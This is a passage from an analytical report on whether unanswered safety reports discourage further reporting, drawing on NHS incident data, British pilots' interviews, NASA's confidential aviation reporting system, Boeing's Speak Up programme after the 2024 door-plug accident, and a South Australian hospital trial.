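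The national figures show little sign that this has happened. If trusts could answer only a fixed number of reports, a 25% rise in reports would cut the share answered by a fifth, but the Staff Survey's feedback score rose slightly over the period. Trusts may have added staff or learned to answer more efficiently, or the survey question may be too general to detect a decline in individual replies. One study in the rapid review found that a trust took significantly longer to investigate radiation incidents in 2018 than in 2015, though the review's summary does not link the delay to a rise in reports.

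The argument for encouraging many reports is that an organisation cannot fix hazards it never hears about. NHS England warns that a low recording rate may reflect under-recording rather than safety. In general practice, for example, only 573 of England's 6,235 practices recorded anything in LFPSE in the first three months of 2026. They recorded 1,554 incidents, or one for every four practices in the country. It is unlikely that nothing went wrong in the other nine-tenths. A hazard may also show up in several harmless incidents before it injures anyone, so discouraging minor reports could remove the early warnings.

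Both arguments can be right, because reports do not all need the same response. Louch and colleagues include a study of an endoscopy department where staff sorted 73 incidents by the depth of investigation they needed. Six received a full hospital-level investigation, 12 a shorter version and two a structured review, while the department's lead examined the remaining 53. The researchers concluded that this helped with investigation, learning and timely communication with patients and relatives. The summary does not cover replies to the staff who reported, but the same sorting could make those replies feasible too.

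A national framework updated in 2015 set thresholds for the incidents that deserved the most intensive investigation. Its successor, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework of August 2022, is meant to allow a more flexible and proportionate response. The survey scores have barely changed since 2022, so staff do not yet seem to have noticed much difference in feedback.

### More reports with less in them

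A discouraged reporter can keep reporting but put in less effort. She can write two lines where she used to write ten, leave the recommendations box empty, or report only the events that someone would ask about if she didn't report them. A simple count of reports doesn't show any of these changes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital receives 600 reports that its protocols require and 400 voluntary reports of near misses. If discouraged staff report half as many near misses while a new checklist raises the required reports to 900, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,100. Managers who watch only the total would conclude that reporting had improved. Some clinicians already feel that staff complete reports to meet targets rather than to improve care, according to Archer and Colhoun's survey of 581 clinicians at 11 trusts, which Louch and colleagues also include.

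The maternity study provides the most direct evidence of what reports contain. Researchers used AI text-analysis tools to help analyse 400 consecutive reports from 2024, and found mostly short descriptions of tasks. Documentation discrepancies appeared in 29 percent of reports, and communication problems and patient transfer logistics each appeared in 26 percent. The reports contained little about how staff behaved towards one another, yet in interviews clinicians described bullying and conflict that went unreported. They said that near misses also went unreported, as did even serious bleeding after birth when the outcome was good.

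These reports were thin and narrow, but the study has no earlier reports to compare them with, so it does not show that they had become thinner or narrower over time. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to mandatory fields and drop-down menus, lack of time, uncertainty about what counts as reportable, and fear of naming colleagues in a non-anonymous system. Poor feedback may have contributed, but nobody compared reports from staff who had received answers with reports from staff who had not. The researchers also use the phrase "reporting fatigue", but in connection with cluttered software.

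National data show a second possible sign of narrowing. In NHS England's transition report, incidents that caused no physical harm made up 70.6 percent of the monthly average under the old system and 64.3 percent under LFPSE. Their number rose by only 3.4 percent, while low-harm incidents rose by 30 percent and moderate-harm incidents by 89 percent. NHS England doubts that patients were suffering that much more harm. One possible explanation it lists is that staff gave lower priority to minor incidents, as one would expect if they had become choosier about what to report.

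However, much of the drop may come from a change in how incidents are recorded. The LFPSE percentages leave out about 18,000 incidents a month that have no harm grade, most of which probably involved no patient. The old system had almost no ungraded incidents, so staff may well have graded such events as "no harm". Counting the ungraded incidents as no harm raises the LFPSE no-harm share to about 67 percent and the growth in no-harm incidents from 3.4 to 16 percent. NHS England also points out that trusts checked harm grades before uploading them to the old system, and that staff were still getting used to the new one. Since the switch, the no-harm share has stayed close to 64 percent (64.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 64.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026). If staff were steadily giving up on reporting minor incidents, that share should have kept falling.

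## Airline pilots' unanswered reports and the US confidential reporting system

Aircraft record much of what happens in flight, so an airline can sometimes tell when a pilot has not reported something. Hospital wards seldom have comparable records. In the United States, NASA runs an aviation reporting system that receives more than 10,000 reports in most months, although people who file reports learn almost nothing about what came of them. This suggests that a lack of response does not always make people stop reporting.

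### What British pilots heard back

In 2014 and 2015, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British airlines, and the pilots' union BALPA were concerned that pilots might not be reporting everything they should, so they commissioned a study from the London School of Economics. *Investigating Reporting Culture Amongst Pilots* (Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock, 2015) describes interviews with 39 pilots from 11 airlines, all of whom had filed safety reports.

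Most of the pilots did not know what happened to their reports, and they often heard nothing unless the airline needed more details. A few were too busy to care, but most wanted to hear more. Some said that people stop reporting a problem if they have raised it repeatedly and it never goes away. One described a type of keen pilot who sends in report after report, sees no results and gradually becomes discouraged. This matches the definition of reporting fatigue used here almost exactly, although the speaker was describing other people.

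Feedback depended partly on seniority, because experienced pilots could phone the safety department and ask. The CAA gave these pilots no feedback. It told the researchers that it contacted reporters only when an investigation required it and did not investigate most reports further, mainly for lack of time. Pilots could once follow the outcome of reports to the CAA on a web page, but by 2015 they needed special permission to see it, for security reasons. Some pilots concluded from the regulator's absence that reporting made no difference. A minority also suspected that airlines held back reports that should have gone to the CAA, but the researchers could not confirm this.

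The 39 pilots interviewed were a small, self-selected sample. The CAA emailed just over 10,000 licence holders, 504 volunteered, and the researchers chose most of the 39 from the volunteers. Twenty-eight were captains, and 13 flew for British Airways, including a group of six that one volunteer had put together. Pilots who had given up on reporting may have ignored the email, and those with a grievance may have been quick to answer it. All 39 believed that pilots under-report, but the interviews cannot show how many pilots had stopped reporting or why.

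The interviews also came before EU Regulation 376/2014, which governs the reporting, analysis and follow-up of occurrences in civil aviation and applied from 15 November 2015. Feedback still mattered a good deal at one European airline in the summer of 2019, according to a focus group of seven of its safety experts in Sieberichs and Kluge's *Why Commercial Pilots Voluntarily Report Self-Inflicted Incidents*. One expert said of pilots who report their own mistakes that "if there is no feedback, no second report will be written". The British interviews suggest this is too strong, since many of those pilots kept reporting without feedback. The experts recommended sending a standard letter when there are too many reports to answer individually.

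### Reports that the airline expects

The British pilots had a reason to report that was unrelated to feedback. Their airlines used software to search flight data for abandoned landings and for departures from the prescribed speed, heading or height, so pilots knew that the airline would notice such an event and expect a report. Some feared a reprimand if they didn't send one, and others wanted to avoid having to explain themselves later. They therefore reported events they did not consider dangerous, such as abandoning a landing on instructions from air traffic control. Without such monitoring, one pilot would not have reported a mistake with the wing flaps that the crew had corrected in good time.

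The earlier rule for when to report, pB > c + qL, leaves this motive out. Let G be what a person gains simply by having filed a report, whether or not anyone acts on it. She then reports if

pB + G > c + qL

In the earlier example, c + qL was 20. If G is more than 20, the pilot keeps reporting even after her belief p has fallen to zero. If the software cannot detect the event, G is zero and she stops after two unanswered reports, as before. The same pilot could therefore keep reporting some events indefinitely but stop reporting others.

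This makes reporting fatigue hard to measure with flight data. An airline can compare reports with events only where its software detects the events, and pilots have the most reason to report those events whether or not they get feedback.

Reports filed for this reason may also contain little information. The experts in the focus group described two-line "alibi" reports, which pilots file to protect themselves in case the flight data reveal a minor incident. These resemble the thin hospital reports described earlier, but the motive is clearer. Flight data can correct a pilot's account. In one case, a crew thought their aircraft had banked by no more than 25 degrees, and the recording showed 50, though it could not explain why they had misjudged the angle. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Beyond Reporting* that reporting systems depend more on such complementary data and on workplace culture than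 on the existence of a channel.

Many of the British pilots' concerns do not show up in flight data. They spoke of exhausting rosters, short turnarounds, pressure to carry as little fuel as possible and poor cooperation between the two pilots. Many thought airlines did not want to hear about dangers caused by commercial pressure, so there was no point in reporting them. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock concluded that staying silent about such problems had become normal where experience suggested that reporting was a waste of time. The belief that reporting was futile seems to have had its greatest effect on these reports, which pilots could leave unwritten without anyone noticing.

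### Fear differs more than feedback does

Most of the British pilots trusted their airline not to punish an honest mistake that they reported. But pilots without a secure contract, and first officers whose promotion did not depend on seniority, feared that too many reports, or unwelcome ones, would mark them as troublemakers and keep them from getting a promotion, a permanent contract or a job at another airline. Some pilots had been called in for a talk after reporting and found it intimidating. A just culture does little about this fear, because it protects pilots who report their own mistakes, and a pilot who reports an exhausting roster has not made one.

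Job insecurity could also increase reporting. Some first officers worried more about getting into trouble for not reporting than for reporting, and captains described new pilots who reported more than they needed to. In the extended rule, a precarious job raises both G and qL, so it makes pilots more likely to file reports the airline expects and less likely to file those it doesn't want.

In *Whether Report?* (2023), James Norman, an American airline pilot who also works on safety for a pilots' union, summarises a survey with about 400 responses, followed by confidential interviews with pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and dispatchers (who share operational control of a flight from the ground). Lack of feedback strongly discouraged all four groups from reporting. Interviewees said they had memorised the automated email that follows each report, so a standard letter of the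 kind the European experts recommended may soon lose its effect.

Punishment, however, differed by group. Almost all controllers and maintenance staff said that their programmes offered few resources to fix problems, and that any response was often punitive or felt that way. Pilots and dispatchers worked in a more supportive environment, where a pilot's report might lead to a debriefing, simulator time or changes by the airline or regulator.

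Norman also estimated how much each group under-reports by adjusting its number of reports to NASA for the size of the group. His estimates were about 96 percent for maintenance staff, 50 percent for controllers and 32 percent for dispatchers, apparently measured against pilots. Missing feedback cannot easily explain these gaps, because all four groups complained of it. Fear explains them somewhat better, but the estimates are rough. Mechanics may encounter reportable events less often than pilots do, and controllers may send some reports to their separate programme, which has its own protection.

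Norman also found that a good just culture largely relieved the frustration of not hearing back. This complicates the claim that protection from punishment does nothing about futility. Staff who trust their managers may assume that an unanswered report still led to action, in which case silence would lower p by less. Other staff look into events themselves. One controller reviewed the recordings of an event before reporting it because he did not trust the review committee to send him its findings. Pilots and dispatchers were starting to do the same with aircraft position data. They can learn from this data what happened in the air, but not what anyone did about it.

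### Mechanics who keep quiet

Maintenance staff have received less attention than pilots, but Under and Gerede (2021), in *Silence in Aviation*, analysed a 2016 survey of 483 maintenance workers in Turkey. Respondents rated possible reasons for not reporting on a five-point scale. The researchers used factor analysis to find which answers tended to go together, and 25 statements fell into four groups.

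| Reasons for not reporting | Statements | Share of variance explained | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting relationships, colleagues or the company | 9 | 19.9% | 2.48 |
| Reporting is a bother, or not my job | 7 | 15.6% | 2.16 |
| No feedback, cover-ups, insincere managers | 5 | 13.8% | 2.61 |
| Fear of punishment | 4 | 11.1% | 2.48 |

People who complained about missing feedback also tended to suspect that managers had covered up earlier reports and were insincere in encouraging new ones. Fear of punishment formed a separate group, which supports treating futility and fear as different attitudes. They do overlap, however. Before the researchers separated the groups, a single component accounted for 40 percent of the variance, so people who agreed with one kind of reason for not reporting tended to agree with the others.

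Under and Gerede call the protection of relationships the primary reason for silence because that group of survey statements explains the largest share of the variation in people's answers. But that share tends to rise with the number of statements in a group. The group that includes missing feedback has the highest average rating, though its lead is small and all four groups average below the midpoint of the scale. The survey did not measure how often anyone reported.

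Some errors go unreported because people don't recognise them, not because they lack motivation. Twyman (2015), in *Reporting Error in Aircraft Maintenance*, surveyed maintenance engineers online and found that lack of feedback, company support and training all affected whether they used reporting systems. For Twyman, perhaps the most significant finding was that engineers believed they would report an error but were not good enough at recognising one. Better feedback would help with recognition only if it taught engineers what counts as an error.

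### When fewer reports lead to less action

According to BALPA's *The ‘Reporting Vicious Circle’*, some of the union's members feel growing commercial pressure and either fear reprisals or expect nothing to change, so they report less. The airline then sees few reports about a hazard and concludes that the risk is under control. The regulator has no evidence to the contrary and does not intervene. Since nothing changes, pilots become even less inclined to report. The article offers no figures, and a union has its own reasons to criticise commercial pressure, but the mechanism is plausible.

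In the earlier hospital example, a drop in reports let the safety office answer a larger share of the rest, which brought some people back, but at an airline a drop can make action less likely because managers take a small number of reports to mean a small problem. One report may be enough to correct a wrong symbol on a chart, while an airline may not change an exhausting roster until many pilots complain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a roster exhausts 40 pilots and the airline will change it after 30 complaints. If 11 pilots have already given up reporting, only 29 complaints arrive, the roster stays, and the 29 pilots who complained have a reason to give up too.

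When an organisation's report numbers fall, it can rarely tell whether people have become less willing to report. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a voluntary reporting programme for American charter operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. Possible explanations include winter weather, better safety and lower participation. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, suggested that lower participation could be the more likely cause, because NASA's system was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. But NASA's reports come mostly from airlines, whose pilots may behave differently from charter pilots.

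The decline did not continue at the same rate. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives 2,079 reports for the year. Subtracting the 1,072 from the first half leaves an average of 168 a month for the second half, more than in June. The foundation saw the lower number of reports as an encouraging sign of effective safety work, but said it would watch the trend in case "Reporting Fatigue" was a factor.

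### How the American system handles a report

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to someone other than the regulator, and NASA has received the reports since April 1976. Unlike a company's internal channel, such as Boeing's, ASRS is independent of both employers and the regulator.

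NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else files a form online or by post, or an airline forwards a copy of a report from its own system. The top of the form, called the ID strip, contains the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They pass accounts of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. If a report describes a hazard that someone should deal with, they remove identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that can act on it.
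3. Analysts choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA stamps the ID strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details and destroys the original report.
5. The reports chosen for closer study enter a public database.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still record the violation, but it waives any fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation in the previous five years. The reporter must prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the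 violation, or of when she should have known about it. The waiver does not apply to controllers covered by their own programme.

The stamped strip only confirms that a report was received, but it is far more useful to a pilot than an automated email because it can save her from a suspension.

The same procedure makes personal feedback almost impossible, because once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original, it no longer knows who filed the report. NASA also cannot fix hazards itself. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised NASA that it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. The person who reported the confusing marking could learn of this response from NASA's publications or by seeing the repainted X.

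ASRS instead gives collective feedback, which tells the whole profession what reports have revealed but doesn't tell individual reporters what happened to theirs. NASA has published excerpts from reports in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, since 1979, and says the newsletter typically receives over 1.5 million reads a year. NASA also credits reports with contributing to well-known changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting activity in the cockpit at critical stages of a flight. Collective feedback is inexpensive, since the contract for processing ASRS reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing.

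### Why the reports keep arriving

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2019 it received 107,879 over the year. The annual total fell to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the drop in flights during the pandemic, and was back up to 106,087 in 2023. NASA's upper estimate for 2025 was 126,000. By April 2026, ASRS was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received only 8,846 that February.

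A reporter has little chance of seeing a direct result. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280. If a pilot cared only about prompting an alert, p would be around 0.004, while the frightened nurse in the earlier example needed a p of 0.364 before she would report. The comparison is crude, because reports are also used in research and several may contribute to one alert. Still, hope of an alert can hardly explain why over 100,000 reports are filed each year.

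Most reports reach NASA without a separate decision to write to it. In NASA's 2025 estimate, airlines forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports (85 percent) from their own systems, and people file the other 18,900 directly. NASA (2008) put online forms at about half of direct submissions and a fifth of all intake, which implies that about two fifths of reports came in directly, or roughly 18,000 of the 45,603 received in 2007. NASA's count of 13,300 online forms in about ten months points to a higher figure, perhaps 30,000 a year. Direct filing has therefore barely grown and may have shrunk while the total has nearly tripled, and forwarding accounts for practically all of the growth.

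The people behind the forwarded reports chose to report to their airline, which can investigate, change a procedure and reply, even if Norman's interviewees found that it often didn't reply. High intake at NASA is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to NASA's silence. The direct reports are better evidence, and the penalty waiver probably matters a great deal to the people who file them. General aviation pilots, who mostly fly outside the airlines, sent 1,418 reports in February 2026. That pace would produce about 17,000 a year, nearly as many as the whole direct total, although some of theirs may also be forwarded copies. Lawyers for AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, tell this group in AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat* that they frequently recommend filing because it can keep a pilot flying. NASA expects a significant loss of safety data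 if the protections disappear, though it has an interest in keeping the programme as it is.

The penalty waiver cannot explain all the reports. Flight attendants sent 1,302 reports in February 2026, and they are less likely than pilots to have broken a flying rule. Many hazards, such as a confusing sign, involve no violation by the person who reports them. NASA's published counts do not show how many reporters risked a penalty.

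The case for collective feedback is weaker. Nobody seems to have compared reporting by people who read *CALLBACK* with reporting by people who don't. Britain has a similar confidential programme, CHIRP. The pilots in Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock's study enjoyed reading its publication but thought it had no influence, and none of those interviewed had ever reported to CHIRP. Interesting stories from other people's reports evidently don't persuade readers to report if they doubt that reports change anything. NASA may do better because it can point to rules that reports helped to shape. The 640 public comments on its 2025 filing were overwhelmingly supportive, but some asked NASA to do more to identify trends in the reports and tell the aviation community about them.

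Habit is harder to test because it would look much the same in the figures as a continuing wish for protection. Pilots have had "NASA forms" for fifty years, and the newsletter encourages them to file with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" Habit could keep people filing long after they have stopped thinking about the outcome, but it does not explain how they started.

ASRS shows that reporting can continue without personal feedback. People will keep filing if the receipt is valuable in itself, or if someone else forwards the report for them. But silence may still discourage people who report mainly to get something fixed. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers all told Norman that missing feedback discouraged them, while the number of reports to NASA was recovering strongly from the pandemic.

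Because NASA removes names, it cannot tell whether this month's reporters have filed before. Intake could therefore stay steady even if many people gave up after one unanswered report, as long as newcomers replaced them. The airlines' own records might show whether a pilot who hears nothing files again, but according to Norman, the FAA treats individual airlines' reporting figures as protected data.

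## Boeing's Speak Up programme before and after the 2024 door-plug accident

Reporting a defect at an aircraft factory may delay a delivery, so the employer has a commercial reason to prefer that staff stay silent. Boeing asks its staff to report anyway, mainly through Speak Up, an internal online portal launched in 2019 after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. Employees can use it to raise concerns about product safety, workplace safety, production quality and ethics.

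On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries, according to *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation* by Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Reports to Speak Up then roughly tripled within a year. Boeing now presents the increase as a sign of trust, but several other things changed at the same time.

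### What the expert panel heard

The FAA convened a panel of outside and in-house experts in March 2023, under a law Congress passed after the MAX crashes. The panel finished in February 2024, so most of its work came before the door-plug accident, which it did not investigate. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Each interview lasted at least an hour, and the Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member.

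Interviews can reach people who avoid reporting systems and so are missing from counts of reports. But the panel rarely gives numbers for its findings on reporting, so readers cannot tell whether "some employees" means five or fifty. Some interviewees also said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

The panel could not identify a clear and consistent way to report a safety concern. Employees did not understand which reporting system to use or when, and preferred to tell their managers rather than use any of the systems, including Speak Up. Some managers may have handled these concerns well, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved them systematically. The concerns did not consistently reach Boeing's safety management system, the company-wide process for finding hazards and controlling risks.

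The panel found that Boeing did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports. The panel warned that missing or late feedback endangered the safety management system. Employees in all roles already doubted that the system would last. Boeing's slogan was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw plenty of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening.

On retaliation, the panel found that the managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline might also investigate safety reports, including those from their own staff. This made some employees hesitate to report. Employees also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous. The panel was also concerned about the roughly 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. A reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against them, but managers could still do so through salaries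 and furlough rankings. Some of these employees described changes to their assignments that they had not requested.

The evidence that fear deterred people from reporting is more direct than the evidence that missing feedback did. The panel linked fear to employees' hesitation. It linked missing feedback to the programme's survival, but did not describe anyone who had stopped reporting because they got no reply. The panel therefore did not find reporting fatigue at Boeing, though it found a condition that could cause it.

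The preference for managers is hard to interpret because the panel does not explain it. Employees who reported to their managers presumably trusted them, or at least trusted them more than the portal, since someone who fears her manager would be unlikely to report to him. They may also have liked getting an answer on the spot.

### What Boeing changed

Boeing has since changed who investigates a report and what the person who filed it is told. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*, employees had asked for more confidentiality and clearer information about how the company handled their concerns. Employees can now submit reports confidentially or anonymously, and Boeing assigns each report to someone other than the employee's direct manager. Those who file reports receive live status updates and can follow all their reports on a private dashboard. Employees can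 also see company-wide data on the number of reports and their outcomes.

The new rule on investigators may not go as far as the panel wanted. The panel was worried about investigators anywhere in the reporter's chain of command, but the rule, as Boeing describes it, excludes the direct manager and not that manager's boss. Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* describes the evaluator as someone unconnected to the employee or the manager, which is stricter than Boeing's own wording.

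Some reports get a more independent review. Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) describes a committee of Boeing, the machinists' union in Washington state and the FAA that examines certain product-safety reports from union-represented staff. The panel had recommended such agreements at every Boeing site.

The FAA agreed in September 2024 with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*). The FAA had already cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2024). Boeing wrote in its 2025 report that every action was complete or substantially underway.

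In June 2025, the NTSB blamed the accident on poor training, guidance and oversight at Boeing (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*). It also asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on safety culture at Boeing's commercial aircraft business (*In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*). The FAA told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it had fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing and would continue its "aggressive oversight".

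Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) lists further investment in Speak Up during 2025, aimed at confidentiality and at telling reporters the status and resolution of their reports. This is Boeing's own account of its system, and it does not show how often reporters receive an explanation rather than only a change of status.

### How much reporting rose

Boeing mostly publishes growth rates, but several of its statements are consistent enough to reconstruct the pattern. A Boeing vice president quoted by SupplyChainBrain said that January and February 2024 brought as many reports as all of 2023. Those two months therefore ran at six times the 2023 monthly average, which matches Boeing's claim of a rise of more than 500 percent over the same months of 2023. Boeing gives a 220 percent rise for 2024 as a whole. On its website in 2026, Boeing says that reporting nearly quadrupled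 between 2023 and 2025.

| Period | Average monthly reports (2023 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 |
| January–February 2024 | about 600 |
| March–December 2024 | about 260 |
| 2025 | a little under 400 |

The annual totals suggest steady growth, but the monthly averages show a surge, a fall of more than half and then a second rise of perhaps 40 to 50 percent. The surge may have lasted a little longer than the table suggests, because a spokesperson in Fox Business' *Boeing's tip line submissions were up 500% on the year* gave the same 500 percent increase for the whole first quarter. If that is right, the monthly average for the rest of 2024 was about 230.

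Reporting was also growing before the accident. Employees submitted twice as many reports in 2022 as in the previous year, according to Boeing's *2023 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023), which called the increase evidence of a shifting culture. But the panel, which began work a few months after the 2022 increase, found that many of the employees it interviewed distrusted Speak Up's anonymity and preferred to avoid the programme. The increase after the accident therefore doesn't prove that employees trust it either.

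### What could explain the rise

The number of Speak Up reports can be written as

R = N × s × k

where N is the number of concerns that employees notice, s is the share they raise with anyone at Boeing, and k is the share of those that they enter in Speak Up. Only s measures willingness to report, but R rises if any of the three does.

The accident may well have prompted people to look harder for problems, or to report ones they had known about for years, since it cannot have made Boeing's factories six times as dangerous overnight. A backlog of known problems would produce a burst of reports that soon fades, as happened in early 2024. Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 employees that year to identify and report product hazards, which could raise N for longer.

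Because so many concerns used to go to managers, a change of channel could greatly increase the number of Speak Up reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employees raise 1,000 concerns a year and enter 100 of them in Speak Up. If a campaign persuades them to enter 400 instead, Speak Up's volume quadruples even though the total number of concerns stays the same. That would still be an improvement, since Boeing can track those reports, but the increase would not show whether silent employees had begun to speak.

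Boeing at first attributed the increase to promotion. Its spokesperson told Fox Business that the company had promoted Speak Up more heavily after the accident. Boeing later attributed the growth to trust. Promotion probably did matter, but it does not easily explain the rise in tips to the FAA, because advertising an internal portal would not normally send people to the regulator. According to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024), the FAA received 126 whistleblower tips about Boeing between 5 January and the end of May 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. That is a more than 25-fold rise in the monthly rate, far more than Speak Up's. Publicity about the accident could have increased both by making action seem more likely and more worthwhile. The FAA's numbers are small, though, and some tips may have come from outside the company.

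There is some evidence that fear has fallen, but only from surveys of the staff who act on the FAA's behalf. In 2022, 24.1 percent of respondents in this group worried about retaliation for reporting concerns. Boeing describes the surveys in its next two safety reports but does not update that figure. It does report that the share who had experienced interference with their work fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. On its website, it cites a statistically significant improvement up to 2025. Less interference does not necessarily mean less fear, and these employees have protections that mechanics lack. Boeing also states flatly that employees "are not retaliated against for speaking up", but this describes its policy more than a finding.

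The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback* describes an internal survey that the chief executive presented in April 2025. It showed that employees did not trust senior leadership and that only 27 percent would highly recommend Boeing as a place to work. Employees may trust a reporting channel more than they trust executives, but they may also report often because they are worried about the company.

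Better feedback is very unlikely to have caused the surge of early 2024. The panel was still finding that reporters did not reliably hear back, and Boeing's safety report that spring did not mention the status updates or the dashboard. Feedback could have contributed to the second rise, in 2025, when publicity about the accident had presumably faded and reporters could follow their cases. The timing is consistent with a reversal of reporting fatigue, but equally consistent with less fear of reporting, because Boeing strengthened confidentiality at about the same time and continued the training and promotion.

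### Data that would separate the explanations

Boeing could test most of these explanations with records that it probably holds already.

| Explanation | Data needed | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of old concerns | When each reporter first noticed the hazard | Early 2024 reports mostly describe older hazards |
| More hazards | Defects that audits and inspections find | Defects rise along with reports |
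| Change of channel | Concerns that employees raise with managers | Speak Up grows but the total does not |
| Less fear | The same question on retaliation, put to all staff every year | Reporting grows most where fear falls most |
| Better feedback | Whether each reporter got an explained outcome, and whether she reported again | Those who got an explanation return more often |

Boeing publishes a measure of defects that does not depend on people's willingness to report them, the hours spent correcting faulty work. Boeing says these rework hours improved by 25 percent between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Its public Speak Up figures stop at 2025, so the two measures cannot yet be compared over that period.

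Boeing also publishes outcomes for its ethics office, a separate channel from Speak Up. Between November 2024 and October 2025, the office received 4,624 requests for an investigation. Of these, 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, and Boeing reports a substantiation rate of 42 percent. Equivalent figures for Speak Up would show whether the extra reports from the campaign described problems Boeing could confirm or were mainly duplicates and vague complaints.

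The most useful measure of reporting fatigue would be the share of reporters who file again. Boeing, unlike NASA, can probably calculate this, because each reporter's private dashboard tracks her reports. But reporters who receive a full explanation may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect whether they file again, such as having described a clearer problem or having a manager who encourages reporting. Boeing could have reduced this difficulty by giving the dashboard to some sites a few months before others and comparing how many earlier reporters at each group of sites filed again.

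## Experiments on whether answering reporters brings more reports

In hospitals and public services, researchers have made roughly the comparison that Boeing could make with its dashboard. Unlike the surveys, their studies count the reports people file after someone responds.

An organisation can acknowledge a report, explain what it found or decided, or make a visible repair, meaning a change that the reporter notices or hears about. An explanation may include reasons for doing nothing. These responses could have very different effects, but most of the experiments combined them.

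In 2009, Benn and colleagues carried out a systematic review and interviewed experts from high-risk industries to identify the main kinds of feedback on incident reports, according to Imperial College London's *Enhancing feedback from incident reporting*. They found limited evidence on which kinds work in health care, and pointed to the practical knowledge of safety managers in other industries. Moeller, Rasmussen and Nielsen found no suitable questionnaire for measuring feedback when they surveyed Danish staff for *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system* (2018), so they wrote their own, based partly on Benn's work.

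### Hospital trials that changed several things at once

The barrier survey by Evans and colleagues helped shape a controlled trial in South Australia. Ten hospital units each used a package of changes for 40 weeks, starting between June and August 2003, while ten similar units carried on as before. The researchers assigned units at random in two regional hospitals, but recruitment problems prevented this in the four city hospitals.

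The package addressed most of the complaints in the survey. It cut the report form from three pages to one and added a telephone line where nurses took reports at any hour. Staff learned what to report and how the law protected them. Because some managers were said to have used reports against staff, a patient safety manager received every report first. For feedback, staff got four newsletters and regular meetings about recent incidents, and people who reported serious harm got an individual reply.

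Compared with the control units, reports rose by 60.3 per 10,000 bed days in inpatient areas (95 percent confidence interval 23.8 to 96.8) and by 39.5 per 10,000 visits in emergency departments (17.0 to 62.0). The researchers could not show a rise in intensive care or among doctors in inpatient areas.

Individual replies can explain little of the increase. Only 131 of the 1,275 reports from the ten units, about a tenth, received one. Anonymous reports, which nobody could answer individually, rose by 20.2 per 10,000 bed days and emergency visits combined, very roughly a third to a half of the whole increase. The newsletters and meetings may have encouraged anonymous reporters, but so may the shorter form and the promise that their manager would not see who had written it.

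One comparison within the trial seems to favour feedback. Doctors in the three units that held at least three feedback sessions for doctors filed more reports than doctors in the other seven units combined. But doctors filed only 57 reports in total. The sessions also depended on doctors turning up, so units with more interested doctors would have had more sessions and more reports even if feedback had no effect. Doctors also reported more where the head of their unit had attended a workshop on investigating incidents (35 reports against 14), which may reflect the same interest.

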